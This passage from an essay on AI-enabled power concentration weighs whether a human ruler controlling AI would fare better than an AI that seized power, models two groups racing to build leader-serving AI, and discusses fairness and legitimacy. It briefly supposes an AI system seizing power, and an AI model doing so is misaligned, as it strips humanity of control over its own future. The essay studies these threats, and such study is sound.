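where 1.94 is how many standard deviations below the mean the bottom 7% are on average. If $\rho = 1$, this is 0.11 as before, but if $\rho = 0.3$, it is 0.38.

Davidson fears the connection is strong for human rulers. He expects the kind of person who would take over the world to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. He thinks people vary a lot in how moral they are, though AI systems might vary more, and that people are more likely than AI systems to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. But like Habryka, he expects some bad people to behave better once they are secure and have everything they need, because they would gain less by mistreating others.

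He adds that people are more likely to make enormous mistakes, for example when they face threats. A ruler who followed good AI advice could avoid these mistakes, so this is a problem mainly for rulers who don't follow such advice.

A human ruler could do better than an AI system that seized power and still lose most of the value that acting on everyone's combined preferences would achieve.

### Racing, fairness and legitimacy

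Some other reasons to include everyone don't depend on how good the future would be under a single ruler. One is what people will do to become that ruler.

Suppose that two groups are each building an AI that will carry out their own leader's wishes. Each group values its own leader's future at 1, the other leader's at $r$, and a disaster that leaves nothing at 0. If both groups are careful, the risk of disaster is 10%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. If one group rushes while the other is careful, the risk rises to 20%, but the group that rushes wins 80% of the time when there is no disaster. Each group then compares

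$$0.9\,(0.5 + 0.5r) \quad \text{with} \quad 0.8\,(0.8 + 0.2r)$$

where the first is what it expects if both are careful and the second is what it expects if it alone rushes. With $r = 0.2$, these are 0.54 and about 0.67, so it rushes. If both groups rush and the risk of disaster rises to 30%, each expects only $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$, which is less than they would both get by being careful.

In this example, a group gains nothing by rushing when $r$ is above about 0.66, whatever the other group does. Habryka argues that people underestimate $r$. He thinks it matters much more that some human wins than which human does, so he criticises those who would rather have the United States build AI first than slow down and risk China doing so. If Habryka is right about Putin, there is less reason to race against Putin.

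An agreement that the winner will act for everyone removes the motive to rush more directly, because the future is then the same whoever wins. If each group values that future at 0.8, it expects $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ when both are careful and 0.64 if it rushes. The agreement works only if each group trusts the other to keep the promise after winning, when nobody could enforce it.

Habryka concedes much of this. He wants broad representation, partly because his own values would serve him better than Putin's, but more because he thinks humanity shouldn't reward people who race fastest or endanger everyone else to gain supreme power. He suggests it might even be right to commit in advance to destroying everything rather than let such a person have it. The commitment would apply only to people who made a catastrophe more likely by seizing the future, not to someone who ended up in charge through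 nobody's fault.

Such a commitment is hard to make credible. If somebody won the race anyway, carrying out the threat would destroy a future that Habryka expects to be far better than nothing. The threat makes sense only if it deters people from racing, and a reckless person may not believe it. An agreement to include everyone doesn't require anyone to destroy the future if the agreement fails.

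Fairness would matter even if a usurper's future were just as good as the aggregate's. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of ruling, while nearly everybody has no chance in a struggle for power. One commenter's list of people who might plausibly rule through AI included the heads of a handful of companies, the leaders of China and the United States, and a few possible future presidents. Being first to build a machine doesn't give someone a better claim to decide how other people's descendants will live. Yudkowsky's view that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else applies to everyone on that list.

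Legitimacy is a separate question of whether people have reason to accept a decision as binding. A kind slave owner may treat his slaves well, but they still live by his permission. The subjects of a kind ruler who controlled every galaxy would be in a similar position. They might accept a ruler chosen by a lottery that everyone, including the losers, had agreed to beforehand, but they have no such reason to accept one who took power without their agreement.

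Counting everyone's preferences doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. If 51% of people vote to persecute the other 49%, having had a vote gives the minority little reason to accept the result. Idealising preferences adds another problem. Suppose Ann rejects a plan for the galaxies, and the people carrying it out tell her that she would approve of it after a thousand years of reflection. Even if they are right, she hasn't agreed to the plan, and she could reasonably ask them to wait until she has done that reflection.
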